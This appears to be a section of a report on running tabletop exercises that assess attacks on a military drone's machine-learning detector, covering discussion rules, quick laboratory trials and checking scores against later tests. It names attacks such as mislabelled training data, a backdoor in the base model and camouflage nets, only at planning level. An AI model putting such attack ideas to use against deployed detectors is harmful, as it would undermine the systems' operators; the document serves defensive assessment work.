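The Department of War lists more than 30 common problems with table top exercises. One is a minority whose opinion dominates the discussion. The department's remedy is a rule called MOTHMAN, short for "Move on, this has made all nap", which lets the group cut off a speaker and return to the subject later. The department also tells the control team to make sure participants hear every minority view. These two instructions can conflict in an exercise about machine learning, where the minority may be the only data scientist in the room. The group would do better to have everyone write down a score before the discussion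 and then ask the people with the highest and lowest scores to explain them.

Some engineers will insist that their design can't fail. The department suggests asking them "What would happen if…" instead of announcing that an attack destroys the system. For a detector, the leader of the opposing force could ask the developer which kind of vehicle the model does worst on. A proud engineer can respond to that question more easily than to a claim that the model is insecure, and the answer gives the opposing force a place to start.

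If an expert can attend only part of the exercise, the department recommends discussing the attacks relevant to that expert while they are there. Experts who attend only the analysis have less influence, because the department tells participants at the second meeting not to add attacks and to record gaps as future work. The drone team therefore needs its machine-learning specialist to join before the opposing force settles on its list of attacks. If the specialist joins late and thinks of a serious attack, the team should make an exception and add it.

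Participants only imagine the effects of an attack, and this is the hardest weakness to correct. The department wants attacks to be plausible but doesn't require anyone to show that they work. An experienced engineer can often tell from a diagram what happens if a data link fails. Trained models are less predictable, according to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center for cybersecurity. The group could take a harmless attack seriously because the opposing force sounds confident, or dismiss a serious one because the developer does.

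Short laboratory trials reduce this problem. The department already asks participants to look for obvious tests that would be easy to run in a laboratory, but only at the third meeting, after they have agreed on the scores. Running the trials one meeting earlier would let the results affect the scores. The meetings are usually two to three weeks apart, which is enough time to retrain a small model or show a detector some altered images.

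The team can't run a trial for all 54 attacks. It should choose attacks whose written scores differ by at least two grades and that someone can try in less than a week. Trying a different net on a stored set of images might take a day. Trying a backdoor in the base model would probably take too long, so the team should leave that score as a range and recommend the full test.

A trial can also mislead, because a small model may learn wrong labels more or less easily than the full one, and a net inserted into a stored image doesn't move in the wind. An attack that works in the trial is worth testing properly. If it fails, the team has ruled out only one version of it, so the opposing force should get a chance to change the attack before the group lowers its score.

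### Checking the exercise against later tests

The Department of War says that a table top exercise gives leaders "demonstrated means of exploitation", although the opposing force doesn't have to demonstrate anything. It also says that testing is the most effective way to settle doubts about the findings. Early exercises revealed a USB threat, which is the best evidence in the department's guide that table tops find real problems, but this example doesn't show how often the scores are right.

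A program can measure this by keeping the table and comparing it with later tests, much as Bryant proposed for attack trees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an exercise produces 54 attacks, the program tests the 12 with the highest scores, and nine of them work. The exercise was right about 75% of the attacks it rated most serious. But a table top does the most harm when it gives a low score to an attack that works, and these tests can't detect that error because they leave out the other 42 attacks.

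The program should therefore also test a few low-scoring attacks, chosen at random. If one of six works, about seven of the 42 might work, although with so few tests the true number could be much higher or lower. Laboratory trials would make some of these tests affordable.

The program can estimate what the exercise missed by having testers who haven't seen the table look for attacks, then comparing their list with the table, as with the two STRIDE groups. If the testers find ten attacks that work and seven are in the table, the exercise missed three in ten of the attacks that such testers can find. A team that gives its reserve weeks to outside testers gets this figure at no extra cost.

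For machine learning, the program can also check the predicted error rates. In the label attack, the data scientist's range of 0.10 to 0.50 contained the measured recall of 0.22. If, over several exercises, people's 90% ranges contain the result only half the time, later groups should use wider ranges.

One program would need years to collect enough comparisons, so sharing them would help. The department is working on a library of attacks from past exercises, without the details that identify particular systems. One candidate for the library requires each entry to name a technique from version 11.3 of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog of what intruders do in computer networks. That catalog covers a break-in at a labeling platform but not canvas over a launcher. The library would be more useful for detectors if entries could also cite ATLAS and programs added the later test result to each entry.

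Results also have to arrive before they are out of date. The three steps before reporting take about two to four months, while the drone may get a new model every 90 days. The department suggests a one-day "mini" exercise for quick assessments of small systems. The drone team could hold one before each new model is fielded, reuse the same table, and ask only what has changed in the data, the suppliers and the detector's errors.
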